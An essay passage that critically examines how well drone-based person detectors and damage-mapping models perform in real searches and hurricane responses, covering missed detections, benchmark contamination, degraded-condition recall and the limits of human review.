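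The rules in step 5 save reviewers' time, but they can also remove a picture that shows the missing person. A frame of 4K video measures 3,840 by 2,160 pixels, and shrinking it reduces its area about eightfold. The 209-pixel minimum therefore corresponds to about 1,650 pixels in the original, or a patch roughly 40 pixels square. If each original pixel covers one centimetre of ground, a jacket could pass this test but a shoe could not. If the drone flies twice as high, the patch has to be about 80 centimetres square, and most jackets would fail too.

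The upper limit of four groups causes a different kind of miss. If a hiker lies among flowers, litter and coloured rocks, the software may drop the picture because it contains too many unusual things. A hiker whose clothes are covered in mud may also have no unusual colour for the software to detect.

Even with such losses, reviewers can expect many false alarms over forest. Venkat and Anjali cite work by Nathan and colleagues in which anomaly detectors had a precision below 3.5% on colour pictures from a police search, taken about 300 metres above a forest. That means more than 27 wrong flags for every right one.

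### A detector that did well on its benchmark

The centre's second method was EfficientDet, a neural network that learns from labelled pictures to draw boxes around people. Manzini and Murphy trained it on HERIDAL, the set of mountain photographs that Venkat and Anjali later used. The search was still under way, so they first ran a hastily trained version and then one with about twice as much training.

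After the search, they tested both versions on HERIDAL's test pictures. Under a scoring rule designed for search and rescue, the later version had a recall of 91.4% and a precision of 82.8%. Its average precision, which summarises performance across thresholds, was 91.5%, statistically level with the best published result of 91.7%, even though that model's developers had tuned it on the test pictures. The hasty version had a recall of 61.4%.

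In the photographs from Japan, the hasty version flagged 1,522 images and the later version flagged 1,377. People reviewed all of these and sent four to the search teams. Each of the four contains something odd that the reviewers could not immediately explain, but none appears to show a person. Both versions often marked bushes, rocks and branches as people, and they routinely missed members of the search team who were in the photographs.

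The threshold may explain a little of this, because Manzini and Murphy measured the later version's recall at a threshold of 0.5 but used a stricter threshold of 0.6 in the field.

Manzini and Murphy mainly blame the training pictures. People in the standard datasets often wear bright, clean clothes and stand on trails or open ground, and some are holding drone controllers. Missing people are often muddy, and they tend to seek shelter and move downhill. A detector can also score well on a benchmark because the test images appear in its training data. Venkat and Anjali found that 66 of the 103 test images in one modified release of HERIDAL were exact copies of training images. Manzini and Murphy may have used a different release, but the finding is a reason to be wary of high scores on HERIDAL.

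### Searchers as accidental test targets

In a controlled test such as *AegisBench* (2026), the testers can calculate recall because they know where the people are. In a real search, nobody knows whether the missing person is in the pictures. But the pictures sometimes include members of the search team, who act as unplanned seeded targets. A reviewer can see them and count how many the detector marked.

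Searchers are probably easier to detect than the missing person, since they are more often on their feet and in the open. The detector's recall for searchers is therefore a rough upper limit on its recall for the missing person. If reviewers could identify 100 searchers in the pictures and the detector had marked 40 of them, the search leader should assume a recall of no more than 40% for the missing hiker.

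This greatly changes what an empty result means. As before, suppose there is a 30% chance that the hiker is in the area, and ignore false alarms. With the benchmark recall of 91.4%, an empty result lowers that chance to under 4%. With a recall of 40%, the chance is still about 20%, so a leader who trusted the benchmark would abandon an area that still deserved a search.

Manzini and Murphy do not report how many searchers the detector missed, so its recall in the field is unknown. Someone could count the misses in the pictures they released, but would need to check the unflagged frames too, since many of the misses would be there. The count would also need to account for repeated frames, because a searcher who stays in view for ten seconds appears in 20 frames, which are not 20 separate tests.

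The teams filmed some of the video from low down with the camera slanted, but the detector had learned from pictures taken from above. Missing a searcher in a slanted picture is therefore weaker evidence of how well the detector would do when looking straight down.

### Where Wu-Murad was

In September 2024 a fisherman found Wu-Murad's backpack and one of her shoes near a stream in Totsukawa village. The stream was on a different trail from the one her family thought she was hiking, according to CBS News' *Connecticut woman's remains found over 2 years after she went missing* (2025). Japanese officials searched the area again and found nothing more. Northwest Asian Weekly's *Search for missing hiker ends as remains are identified in Japan* (2025) reported that a member of the original search team went back on 27 April 2025 and found human remains and more of her belongings. DNA testing confirmed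 in May that the remains were hers.

Neither outlet reports whether a drone photographed the place in 2023. If none did, even a perfect detector would have found nothing. The failure to find her is therefore weaker evidence against the software than its failure to detect the searchers. Someone who knows where the remains lay could look for that place among the locations stored with the drone pictures, although some pictures have no stored location.

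Manzini and Murphy complained in 2023 that training datasets often leave out backpacks and clothing, or include them as things the detector should learn to ignore. A detector trained on such data could miss objects like the backpack that eventually led searchers to the right area. *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue* (2026) addresses this gap with a dataset of 31,897 forest images for detecting belongings as clues to a missing person's location.

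### A red helmet on Monviso

Nicola Ivaldo, a 64-year-old surgeon and experienced mountaineer, disappeared in September 2024 on Monviso, a 3,841-metre peak in the Italian Alps. Rescuers searched with helicopters, drones and dogs until 9 October, when snow covered the mountain. ExplorersWeb's *AI Solves the Mystery of Missing Italian Climber* reports that Italy's National Alpine and Speleological Rescue Corps resumed the search the following summer and chose to search the north face based on data from his phone.

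On 29 July 2025, two drones took about 2,600 photographs of 183 hectares in five hours. They flew about 50 metres above the terrain (Knutsson, 2025, *AI drone finds missing hiker's remains in mountains after 10 months*). Software then searched the photographs for colours and shapes that did not match their surroundings, and the same afternoon it picked out a cluster of red pixels.

In NDTV's *Hiker Missing For Nearly A Year Found After AI Spots His Helmet*, which draws on a Wired report, the corps' drone pilot Saverio Isola says the software highlighted a series of "suspicious spots". After a delay for rain and fog, the team got up at four in the morning and flew a drone to the gully where the red pixels were. The pixels turned out to be Ivaldo's helmet, still on his head. The rescuers confirmed the find, at 3,150 metres, on 31 July.

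The second flight was an easy way to rule out a false alarm. The three news reports do not give the number of suspicious spots, so even the software's precision is unknown.

### How flight plans limit later detection

The two searches differed in much more than their software:

| | Wu-Murad search | Ivaldo search |
|---|---|---|
| Ground | Steep forest with a dense canopy | Bare, steep rock and glaciers |
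| Images | 18,759, mostly frames from video | About 2,600 photographs |
| Flights | Three weeks, at various heights and angles | Five hours, about 50 metres above the ground |
| Coverage | Probably a small part of the search area | 183 hectares |
| Bright object | None known to be in view | Red helmet |
| Result | Four images passed on, none showing a person | Helmet flagged the same day |

Settings that keep a filter manageable in one place can make it useless in another. A red helmet on grey rock is close to an ideal target for colour-anomaly detection, but the rules the centre used in Japan might have removed it. A helmet 25 centimetres across covers about 500 pixels if each pixel covers one centimetre of ground, and the minimum under those rules was about 1,650 pixels in a frame of 4K video.

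Coverage is a more basic limit. Murphy and Manzini mapped the flights for which they had locations and concluded that the drones had probably not surveyed the whole area, perhaps because much of it was vertical cliff. They recommend using software that flies the drone in a regular pattern and takes still photographs straight down, each overlapping the next by 60%. With that overlap, every point on the ground appears in at least two pictures.

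A drone's height above the ground affects whether a detector can recognise a person in its photographs. In HERIDAL, the box around a person is on average 64 pixels wide. If a drone with the same camera flies twice as high, the box is 32 pixels wide, which is smaller than most of the detector's training examples. In mountains this can happen without the drone climbing, because the ground drops beneath it. Murphy and Manzini suggest dividing a slope into steps and flying each at its own height, though this does not work on cliffs.

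British mountain rescuers have automated much of this. O'Neill (2024), the national drone officer for Mountain Rescue England and Wales, describes their system in *How drones support mountain search and rescue teams*. The drone's flight path follows the terrain, and its camera tilts to face the slope. Each point appears in six to nine photographs, so the software has several chances to find the same person. If it had a 30% chance of finding someone in each of six photographs, and these chances were independent, it would find them 88% of the time. In practice the chances are not independent, because mud or a boulder can hide someone in all six.

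Pictures taken from straight above suit the detector, but in dense forest they mostly show treetops. The teams in Japan flew below the treeline to see the ground, which produced slanted pictures that the detector had not been trained to handle. Better planning cannot fully resolve this conflict between seeing the ground and suiting the detector.

Airborne optical sectioning avoids some of this conflict by combining thermal pictures taken along a flight path so that the leaves blur out. Venkat and Anjali cite experiments in which a drone using this method found 38 of 42 hidden people. But the drone flew at about one metre per second and covered only about six hectares in eight flights. The method also needs a body warmer than its surroundings, so it would have been little use weeks after Wu-Murad disappeared.

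### Why reported successes overstate how well filters work

The Ivaldo search shows that such a filter can find someone, but not how often it does. A filter that found only one in five people in the same situation (a recall of 20%) would still have some successes, and news reports of them would look the same as those about a filter with higher recall.

Suppose 100 teams use this filter, and the missing person is in the photographs every time. The filter finds 20 people and misses 80. If journalists report 15 of the finds and four of the failures, their readers will see a success rate of 79%. These figures are invented, but a find makes a better story than an empty search. The software's failure in Japan is on record mainly because researchers were running the software and wrote up the result.

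Finds also tend to come from places where detection is easier for the software. In 2023 Murphy and Manzini knew of only three real searches that had used computer vision or machine learning. Only one of them, in Poland in 2021, had found the missing person, who could still walk and was in an open area. The British system's best-known find, a walker's body in Glencoe in 2023, was among exposed slopes and crags.

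One success in three searches does not mean the filter's recall is 33%, because the other two people may never have been in the pictures. Counting failed searches can therefore make a filter look worse than it is, and counting news stories can make it look better.

### Could people have checked every picture?

Defenders of these filters can reply that human searchers also miss things. In Glencoe, ground teams had passed within 50 metres of the walker's body at least twice, according to The Herdwick's *Lake District Mountain Rescue Developed Drone Tech Assists In Scottish Highlands Search* (2023). Murphy and Manzini add that people who inspect drone pictures get tired and may not look at the whole image. David Kovar, of the US search-and-rescue association NASAR, said in Axios' *Lost in the wild?* (2025) that AI can "dramatically reduce the time to process imagery" and is more accurate than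 people.

The argument about time is strongest in the first days, when the missing person may still be alive and a quick, imperfect result can be worth more than a thorough one a week later. It is weaker for these two searches, because Wu-Murad had been missing for more than three weeks when her family contacted the centre, and Ivaldo for more than ten months. Murphy and Manzini themselves write that private searches lack the time pressure of the official search, because by then the person is presumed dead.

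Manzini and Murphy considered it impractical to inspect all 18,759 images. One person would need 52 hours at ten seconds per image, or 313 hours at a minute each. That is a lot of tiring work, but several people could share it, and the private search continued for almost four weeks after the family's request. The centre's staff already looked at as many as 8,133 images that the software had flagged, depending on how much the three sets overlapped, and left at least 10,626 unopened.

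Knutsson's statement that people would have needed weeks or months to check the Monviso photographs also depends on how many people did the checking. At a careful five minutes per photograph, the work would take 217 hours. One person would need between five and six working weeks, and five people would need just over one. The software was much faster, but nobody compared its accuracy with a human team's on the same photographs.

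Searchers can use the software's speed without assuming that the photographs it didn't flag contain nothing. In the Glencoe search, the team looked at the flagged spots on the mountain first. grough's *Rescuers reveal how new drone technology helped find body* (2023) says such teams can analyse the pictures further once they are off the hill, to be more confident about the areas they have searched. In Japan, checking even a random sample of the unopened frames would have given some idea of what the software had missed.

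## How often person detectors miss people in darkness, smoke and dust

The detector that Manzini and Murphy used did well on a benchmark but missed members of the search team in the pictures from Japan. To measure what share of people a detector finds in bad conditions, testers need pictures in which they already know where everyone is. Few such pictures exist from fires, floods or storms.

Amogh Vinaykumar and Prem Kamasani of Flower Mound High School worked around this shortage in *AegisBench* (November 2026). They added simulated smoke, dust, rain or darkness to labelled pictures taken in clear weather. The people stay in the same places, so any fall in recall comes from the added condition.

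### Adding smoke and dusk to clear pictures

The pictures come from two collections. HERIDAL, the set of mountain photographs that Manzini and Murphy also used, supplied 101 test images showing 337 people from high up. SARD supplied 862 video frames with 1,097 labelled people, filmed on lower flights with actors playing lost or injured people.

Vinaykumar and Kamasani trained three detectors on clear pictures from each collection. Faster R-CNN proposes regions that might contain a person and then classifies them, while YOLOv11 does both in a single pass. RT-DETR uses a transformer, the type of neural network used in language models.

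They then simulated nine conditions at three levels of severity. For smoke and dust they used a standard formula from atmospheric optics:

*I* = *Jt* + *A*(1 − *t*)

Here *J* is a pixel's original colour, *A* is the colour of the haze, *t* is the share of light that gets through, and *I* is the resulting colour. In the worst smoke *t* averages 0.25, so on average the colour the camera records is three-quarters haze.

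For darkness, they cut the light to 33%, 13% and 4.5% of the original, then added a blue tint and electronic noise. The darkest level is a loss of about 4.5 stops, where each stop halves the light, and corresponds to dim dusk rather than night.

### Why the threshold stays fixed

For each detector and collection, Vinaykumar and Kamasani chose the threshold that gave the highest F1 score on a separate set of clear pictures, then used that threshold in every condition. F1 is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is precision and *R* is recall, so it is high only when both are high.

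A search team also sets its threshold before the flight, and to choose a better one for smoke it would need labelled pictures of people in similar smoke. If the testers had adjusted the threshold for each condition, they would have measured a best case that no team could reach in the field.

But a fixed threshold can make a failure look worse than it is. Smoke might lower every score while people still score higher than bushes, and a lower threshold would then detect the people. Vinaykumar and Kamasani therefore also report average precision, which covers all thresholds.

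In moderate rain on HERIDAL, RT-DETR found 21.7% of the people at its fixed threshold, but its average precision was 0.497. Average precision cannot exceed the best recall at any threshold, so a lower threshold would have found at least about half of them, with more false alarms.

### Recall by condition

In clear pictures, recall ranged from 74.5% to 89.1%. The table gives the lowest and highest recall among the three detectors when each condition was at its worst.

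| Condition | HERIDAL | SARD |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 74.5–79.2% | 87.9–89.1% |
| Glare on water | 61.4–68.2% | 62.9–66.6% |
| Standing flood water | 32.6–47.2% | 45.9–49.5% |
| Smoke | 14.8–40.7% | 30.3–39.1% |
| Firelight | 8.6–40.1% | 9.9–40.7% |
| Muddy water | 2.4–16.3% | 7.4–19.1% |
| Dust | 7.1–10.4% | 5.0–16.0% |
| Rain | 0.3–5.6% | 77.8–85.5% |
| Motion blur | 0–0.3% | 32.9–47.8% |
| Low light | 0% | 0% |

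Recall in clear weather is a poor guide to which detector to buy. On clear HERIDAL photographs, the recall of YOLOv11 and Faster R-CNN differed by less than three percentage points. In the worst smoke, YOLOv11 found 40.7% of the people and Faster R-CNN found only 14.8%. But in firelight, which wildfires produce along with smoke, YOLOv11 found 14.5% and Faster R-CNN found 40.1%.

A pilot also cannot judge a detector's recall from how hazy the picture looks. The simulated smoke and dust reduced contrast by almost the same amount, but dust lowered recall more than smoke did in all 18 comparisons. On SARD, YOLOv11 found 39.1% of people in the worst smoke and 5.8% in the worst dust. Vinaykumar and Kamasani did not isolate the cause, which could be the brown colour, the patchiness or the grain they added.

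The large gap between the collections for rain and blur is probably weak evidence about the effect of altitude. The software scaled the blur to the width of the picture, so the worst blur smeared each point over 100 pixels in HERIDAL but only 16 in SARD. Most people in both collections are roughly 32 to 96 pixels in size, so the worst blur in HERIDAL was longer than most of them, and few detectors could be expected to cope with that.

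Glare is unusual because a pilot would notice much of the damage it does to detection. With glare, Faster R-CNN's false alarms on SARD rose from 33 to 655, and its precision fell from 96.7% to 51.3%. The pilot might respond by raising the detector's confidence threshold, which would make it miss still more people.

### Nobody found at dusk

With a third of the light left, Faster R-CNN found 45.1% of the people in the HERIDAL photographs and YOLOv11 found 4.7%. RT-DETR, which had the highest recall of the three in clear weather, found nobody. At the darkest level, none of the three detectors found anyone in either collection.

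The fixed threshold does not explain this result. At the darkest level, average precision was 0.010 or less for every detector, compared with 0.785 or more in clear pictures. Such a low figure could also mean that the detectors made a few correct detections among many false ones, but even then, a looser threshold would not give a search team usable results.

Vinaykumar and Kamasani trained YOLOv11 on SARD two more times from different random starting points. Recall at the mildest level of darkness varied from 18.4% to 23.4%, but it was zero at the darkest level every time, so an unlucky training run does not explain the failure either.

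At the mildest level, people were clearly still visible in the data, since Faster R-CNN found almost half of them in the same photographs in which RT-DETR found none. This is less clear at the darkest level, but retraining later recovered some of the people, so the data still contained at least some of the information.

Vinaykumar and Kamasani also tested detection in real darkness. They took the 300 darkest images from part of VisDrone, a public collection of drone images, and checked by eye that each showed dusk or night. YOLOv11 found 2 of the 759 people in them.

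This agrees with the simulation, but darkness may not be the main cause. The night images show lit city streets, while the detector was trained on images of actors in open country. Separating the two effects would require a test on daytime pictures of similar streets, which is missing. If the detector found 60% of the people in those pictures, darkness would be the obvious explanation for the night result, but if it found only 2%, we could conclude almost nothing about darkness from the night images.

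### Boxes that vanish instead of drifting

A detector can fail by putting its box in the wrong place, which a pilot can see, or by drawing no box.

To find out which happens, Vinaykumar and Kamasani compared the boxes a detector drew around people it found in both the clear and the degraded picture. They divided the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover, so identical boxes score 1. For YOLOv11 on SARD, this score never fell below 0.78, while recall fell from 89% to zero. The detector missed more people as the picture degraded, but the boxes it still drew mostly stayed on the person.

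The measure leaves out the worst cases of drift, because when a box overlaps a person too little, the person counts as missed and the box would count as a false alarm. Blur on HERIDAL was an exception to the general pattern, as YOLOv11's remaining boxes scored only 0.62 at the mildest level.

Partial failures may be harder to notice than total ones. In one HERIDAL photograph of 18 people, RT-DETR found 16 in clear conditions and seven in moderate dust. A rescue coordinator who sees seven people correctly marked has little reason to suspect that the detector is failing, and could send only enough help for seven people.

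Vinaykumar and Kamasani conclude that keeping a human in charge does not protect against this kind of failure, because an undetected group of people looks the same on the screen as empty ground. This is true for a pilot who relies only on the detector's boxes. A pilot who also watches the video can see that it is dark or dusty, but would still need to know how those conditions affect the detector's recall.

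### Retraining on darker pictures

An obvious remedy is to train detectors on dark images. Vinaykumar and Kamasani trained each SARD detector further on the original images plus a darkened copy of each. They used only the two milder levels of darkness, so they could still test the detectors on a level absent from the training.

| Detector | Recall at the darkest level, before and after | Average change in 24 other degraded conditions |
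|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0% → 12.1% | +3.7 points |
| RT-DETR | 0% → 5.9% | −4.3 points |
| YOLOv11 | 0% → 18.8% | −1.9 points |

Even the best of these results, a recall of 18.8%, is of little use to a search leader. If there is a 30% chance that the hiker is in the area and the detector finds no one, that chance falls only to about 26%.

Retraining also affected the detectors unevenly. RT-DETR lost more than three points in 17 of the 24 other conditions, and three points in clear weather. Faster R-CNN improved, but after retraining the testers used clear pictures to choose a new threshold, lowering it from 0.96 to 0.65. The lower threshold may account for some of the gain, although confidence scores from two versions of a detector are not strictly comparable.

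On the real night images, YOLOv11 found two of the 759 people before retraining and four after. A supplier who reported only the simulated test could truthfully advertise a large improvement in detecting people in the dark.

### Field tests on a Croatian mountain

Testers can change one condition at a time in a simulation, but a real flood at night combines several. Vinaykumar and Kamasani also did not match their severity levels to measurements from real disasters. A real camera would compensate for dusk by lengthening the exposure or amplifying the signal, which can add blur or noise.

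Outdoor tests have the opposite weakness, because many conditions change at once. Dumenčić, Lanča and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental validation of UAV search and detection system in real wilderness environment*, describe two days of flights over Mount Učka in Croatia. In July 2024 they photographed 28 participants and used the pictures to train a detector. In October they sent 78 volunteers on a treasure hunt to spread them across three zones of the mountain, while drones searched for them automatically.

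They grouped the results by how much ground each pixel covers, which depends on the drone's height and camera. A person 50 centimetres across spans 25 pixels if each pixel covers two centimetres, but only about eight if it covers six.

| Ground covered by one pixel | July | October, first mission | October, second mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5–2.0 cm | 95.6% | 71% | 51% |
| 2.0–2.5 cm | 95.3% | 68% | 37% |
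| 2.5–3.0 cm | 89.7% | 80% | – |
| 3.0–3.5 cm | 88.1% | 37% | – |
| 4.0–4.5 cm | 79.6% | – | – |
| 5.5–6.0 cm | 62.1% | – | – |
| 6.0–6.5 cm | 14.2% | – | – |

Recall generally fell as each pixel covered more ground. It was also much lower in October than in July at the same level of detail. The July figures overstate the detector's performance, because it was trained on pictures from the same day and most of the participants were on one path. In October there was fog, the cameras were different and the surroundings were more varied, and the test doesn't show how much each of these affected recall.

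Even the October figures may be too high, because a volunteer whom no annotator could see does not count as a miss. One camera performed so badly that the annotators could hardly find people in its pictures.

An inflated recall figure can also send the drone to the wrong place. The Croatian system used the July figures to calculate which areas it had searched well, and steered the drone towards the others. If true recall is lower than those figures, the drone leaves an area too early. In the journal version of their paper (2025), the researchers report a correlation of 0.99 between one flight's predicted progress and the progress of its detections. But both totals can only rise during a flight, so they would correlate strongly even if the prediction were far too optimistic.

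Flying low everywhere would improve recall but leave less time to search the rest of the mountain. *Optimal Flight Speed and Height Parameters for Computer Vision Detection* (2025), from the same university, describes a way to balance speed and reliability, tested on cardboard squares. The method multiplies the area covered per second by a score for how reliably the detector finds the squares. At their best settings, the newer of two detectors covered 25% more ground than the older one, but the combined measure was only 10.6% higher, which implies that the reliability score was about 11% lower. A team that follows this method may therefore use a better detector to search faster, and become more likely to miss any one person it flies over.

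### What to report, and what to measure in flight

Vinaykumar and Kamasani propose that anyone who reports on a search detector should include at least five things:

1. Recall in each named condition, such as night, smoke, dust, flood water and rain, at the threshold the team will actually use.
2. A measure that does not depend on the threshold, so that readers can distinguish a badly set threshold from missing detections.
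3. For blur and rain, the size of the images and the typical size of a person in pixels.
4. Precision in each condition, because glare and similar problems also cause false alarms.
5. For any fix, its effect in all the other conditions and on real pictures.

The Croatian results suggest extending the third item to every condition, because recall measured in smoke at one centimetre per pixel would not hold at four centimetres per pixel.

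For the flight itself, they advise measuring the light on the aircraft and warning the operator when it is too dark for the detector. This is cheap, and the operator sees a warning instead of a misleading empty screen. Dust is harder to warn about. A warning based on the picture's contrast, for example, would treat smoke and dust alike, although recall differs greatly between them.

They also recommend thermal cameras for night searches, because these do not need daylight, but they did not test any. *Search and Rescue with Airborne Optical Sectioning* (2020) shows that trees can hide most of a person's heat and that sunlit branches can look as warm as a body. Büttner, Führer and colleagues (2026) report in *High-resolution thermal infrared dataset for airborne person detection in SAR missions* that drones usually carry thermal cameras with only 640 by 512 pixels, and that rescue teams generally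 check the images by eye.

Venkat and Anjali tested a standard detector on thermal recordings that were not used to train it. It found 54.5% of the people, with about one false alarm in every seven frames. A much smaller detector they tested found 32.7% of the people when the training and test images came from the same recordings, but 12.3% when they came from different ones. A team buying a thermal system for night searches should therefore ask which recordings the supplier used to measure the system's recall.

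## Damage maps from drones after Hurricanes Debby and Helene

Unlike a person detector, which leaves most of a photograph unmarked, software that maps storm damage labels every building whose outline it receives. If it misses the damage to a house, the map shows that house as undamaged, and an emergency manager could easily mistake the label for the result of an inspection.

In 2024 a team at Texas A&M University ran software of this kind for the State of Florida after Hurricane Debby in August and Hurricane Helene in September. The team included Thomas Manzini and Robin Murphy, who had also worked on the search in Japan. *Challenges and Research Directions* (Manzini, Perali and colleagues, 2025) found no earlier case of emergency managers using machine learning on small-drone imagery to assess damage during a disaster response.

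### From the flight to the spreadsheet

The process had six steps:

1. A drone team photographs the area. In Florida this was FL-UAS1, a state task force.
2. Mapping software stitches the photographs into one large map in which every pixel has a latitude and longitude.
3. The researchers lay building outlines over the map. The outlines come from a public Microsoft dataset that predates the storm.
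4. A neural network assigns each pixel a damage category, and the software adds up the pixels inside each outline to choose one label for the building. The labels are "no damage", "minor damage", "major damage", "destroyed" and "un-classified", which is for outlines that contain no building.
5. The researchers inspect the output.
6. Emergency managers receive the results.

At first the managers received coloured maps and files for mapping software. The emergency operations centre's only mapping specialist was soon overloaded, so the team added spreadsheets and PDFs with street addresses. Murphy said that some agencies want only the spreadsheet (Magill, 2025, *Inside the Drone-Powered 'Magic Box' for Emergency Management*). A spreadsheet is easier to use, but a manager who has nothing else cannot compare a house's label with its picture.

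Manzini, Perali and Murphy (2025) report in *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* that the software labelled 222 buildings after Debby and 193 after Helene, in about 18 minutes of computing. At other recent disasters, drone teams had delivered between 47 and 369 GB of imagery a day, more than the experts on the scene could examine.

### Training data and accuracy

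*CRASAR-U-DROIDs* (Manzini, Perali and colleagues, 2024) describes the training data, which come from 52 stitched maps of ten American disasters. Working from the pictures, 130 annotators, whom Texas A&M University (2024) identifies as high school students, labelled most of the 21,716 buildings, and the researchers reviewed their work. About half the buildings had no damage and 6% were destroyed. Two-thirds of all the buildings came from Hurricane Ian.

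To simulate a new storm, the researchers trained the model on six of the disasters and tested it on the other four. It reached a macro F1 of 0.554, compared with 0.175 for random guessing. Macro F1 is the F1 score calculated separately for each label and then averaged, so the few destroyed houses count as much as the many undamaged ones. But the score falls both when the model confuses minor damage with major damage and when it labels a destroyed house undamaged, so a manager cannot tell from it how often the model makes the second, more dangerous mistake.

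Manzini and colleagues trained 91 practitioners from 57 agencies that might use the maps. Only one of the practitioners' questions was about the model's performance. They mostly wanted to know whether the output would fit into their existing procedures.

### Losses before the model ran

The Florida agencies flew their drones for their own purposes, and the researchers used whatever suitable imagery became available. Only three flights produced imagery that reached the model:

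| Storm | Place | Date in 2024 | Ground covered by one pixel | Size of file sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debby | Branford | 6 August | 4.51 cm | 14.1 GB |
| Helene | Mayo | 27 September | 1.65 cm | 7.0 GB |
| Helene | Dekle Beach | 28 September | 25.3 cm | 0.015 GB |

The field team had reduced the resolution of the Dekle Beach map to get it to emergency managers sooner over a weak connection. A roof ten metres across spans about 600 pixels at Mayo's resolution but 40 at Dekle Beach's. Even the coarsest map in the training data had twice as much detail as the Dekle Beach map. The researchers judged the model's labels for Dekle Beach invalid and withheld them.

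After the field teams had gone home, the researchers obtained the full-resolution map and reran the model, which changed the labels of 82.6% of the buildings. The outlines also did not line up with the buildings, and correcting this changed 39.1% of the labels.

Both percentages fit a total of 46 buildings, the number of outlines the researchers corrected. Since the 193 buildings counted after Helene include those in Dekle Beach, managers probably received labels for at most 147 of them during the response.

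These percentages are rates of disagreement between two runs, not error rates. The deployment paper describes the 39.1% as a loss of performance, but the comparison does not establish that. However, when two runs label the same building differently, at least one label must be wrong.

Even usable imagery arrived about a day after the researchers heard that a flight had taken place. After Helene, someone had to carry one map to the emergency managers by hand, and the researchers could not process it until the field teams had left. The 18 minutes of computing were a small part of the wait.

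### Which places and people are missing

The three Florida maps show parts of three rural communities. A manager who looked only at the spreadsheet would find no row for a street that no drone had photographed and no sign that the street was missing.

Emergency managers usually send drones to a few areas where they expect damage, based on hazard maps and their knowledge of the community (Manzini, Johnson and colleagues, 2026, *Key Findings for Small UAS for Post-Disaster Damage Assessment*). This is sensible when drones are few, but it misses damage that nobody expected. If a hazard map underestimates flooding along a creek, managers might send no drone to a trailer park there. The finished damage map would not reveal the mistake, because it covers only the places they chose.

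The flights can also affect who gets money. Murphy told Magill that agencies want counts of damaged buildings and roads to support their claims for state and federal reimbursement and to plan what resources to send. If officials treated a drone map as a count for the whole county, they would in effect record no damage wherever no drone had flown.

Helene also did severe damage far from Florida. *Recov-Vision* (2025) describes neighbourhoods in the southern Appalachian Mountains that were among the hardest hit, in a region where only 1.5% of buildings had flood insurance. Florida's task force had no duty to fly there, so their absence from its maps was not a software failure. But these households had few other sources of money for repairs, and stood to lose much if officials relied on a map that left them out.

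In other places, imagery exists but the model is less reliable. After Debby's remnants flooded Tioga County, Pennsylvania, the state's emergency agency sent 456 GB of pictures taken from a crewed aircraft. The model did poorly on them, probably because its training data contained no images of mountains.

Murphy argues that the system could help rural counties that own cheap drones but cannot afford to inspect buildings on the ground. For those counties, an imperfect map may be better than none.

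Manzini and colleagues say that whether managers' choice of flights reflects social bias is outside the scope of their work, which is a reasonable limit for an engineering paper. Someone could test this by comparing the flight areas with damage recorded in another source, such as insurance claims or aid applications, although these also miss people who do not file a claim or apply.

### Roads marked clear

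In both storms the researchers also ran a model that labelled roads. *A Benchmark Dataset for Spatially Aligned Road Damage Assessment* (Manzini, Perali and colleagues, 2025) describes the 657 km of labelled roads used to train and test it. The full scheme had ten labels, for conditions such as flooding, fallen trees and sand, but in Florida the researchers used a version with three. One of these, "Total", also included stretches that the annotators could not judge.

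The table gives the model's F1 scores on disasters that were not in its training data. The road lines came from OpenStreetMap, a public map, and were often slightly offset from the real roads.

| Label | Road lines corrected | Road lines uncorrected | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.912 | 0.904 | 0.484 |
| Partial damage or blockage | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.107 |
| Total damage or blockage | 0.263 | 0.191 | 0.074 |

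The model did worse than random guessing on partial blockages. Its score near zero means it either missed almost all of them or marked far too much clear road as partly blocked. It probably missed them, since so many false alarms would have lowered its score on clear roads. Its score of 0.263 on total blockages means it may have found as few as 15% of them.

In conversations after the storms, practitioners told the researchers that they could tolerate false alarms far better than misses. They immediately inspected roads marked as damaged to find out whether their vehicles could get through, but largely ignored roads marked clear because there were so many.

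"Ignored" could mean that drivers gave the "clear" label no weight and stayed as careful as they would have been without a map. A driver who then met a fallen tree on a "clear" road would only have missed a warning that a correct map would have given. "Ignored" could also mean that drivers checked the map for damage, saw none on their route and set off. They would then be worse off than without the map if it made them less careful. In both cases, nobody inspects the road before a vehicle needs it.

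In an invented example, a map covers 100 stretches of road, ten of which are blocked. The model marks five of the blocked stretches as damaged, along with ten clear ones. Crews inspect all 15 and correct the ten false alarms, but the other five blockages remain among the 85 stretches marked clear. If a relief convoy needs ten of those 85 stretches, and the blockages are scattered at random, the convoy has a 47% chance of meeting at least one blockage. A "clear" label that is right 94% of the time for a single stretch can therefore be inadequate for a whole route.

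Labels that mark a road as clear matter more if software uses them to plan routes. *AI Decision Support for Rapid Post-Disaster Damage Assessment*, by Manzini and Gottron, describes route-planning software based on the road labels. Emergency managers strongly preferred the software's maps in tabletop exercises. Software that avoids roads marked as damaged will send vehicles along roads marked clear, so it can recommend a route through a missed blockage, even if the drivers never look at the labels.

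The practitioners had a good argument for using a weak model. They said they would accept more errors if the results came earlier, when they had little other information. A map that shows a quarter of the blocked roads on the first day can prevent some wasted journeys, as long as nobody treats the other roads as checked.

### What the human check can catch

Researchers inspected all the building labels before managers received them. Manzini and colleagues call human oversight the only practical safeguard for now. This oversight worked at Dekle Beach, where the researchers recognised that the whole map was unreliable. Reviewers can also see when outlines lie beside the houses instead of on them.

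Reviewers can also catch individual misses because they see the imagery. A reviewer who looks closely will notice a hole in the roof of a house that the software labeled undamaged. But the experiments with silent aids give reason to doubt that reviewers will examine houses labeled "no damage" as carefully as they would without the software. The deployment paper does not include the number of labels reviewers changed, so the value of this part of the check is unknown.

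The check also becomes harder as the maps grow. A reviewer who spent ten seconds on each of the 415 buildings would need about 70 minutes, which is manageable. According to a Texas A&M University announcement for a training course, computing a map of 2,000 houses takes roughly seven minutes. Checking those houses at ten seconds each would take about five and a half hours. A reviewer under pressure might look only at the buildings marked as damaged, and would then find the false alarms but not the damaged buildings that the system missed.

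Even a careful reviewer can miss flood damage in an aerial image, because water can ruin the inside of a house and leave the roof intact. *Now you see it, Now you don't* (Manzini, Tripathi and colleagues, 2025) compared the damage labels that people had given to 15,814 buildings in drone images and in satellite images taken within a few days of each other. The two labels differed for at least 29% of the buildings, and the satellite labels showed less damage. Drone images are sharper, but the researchers had no ground inspections, so they could not determine which labels were right or whether both had missed the same flooded houses.

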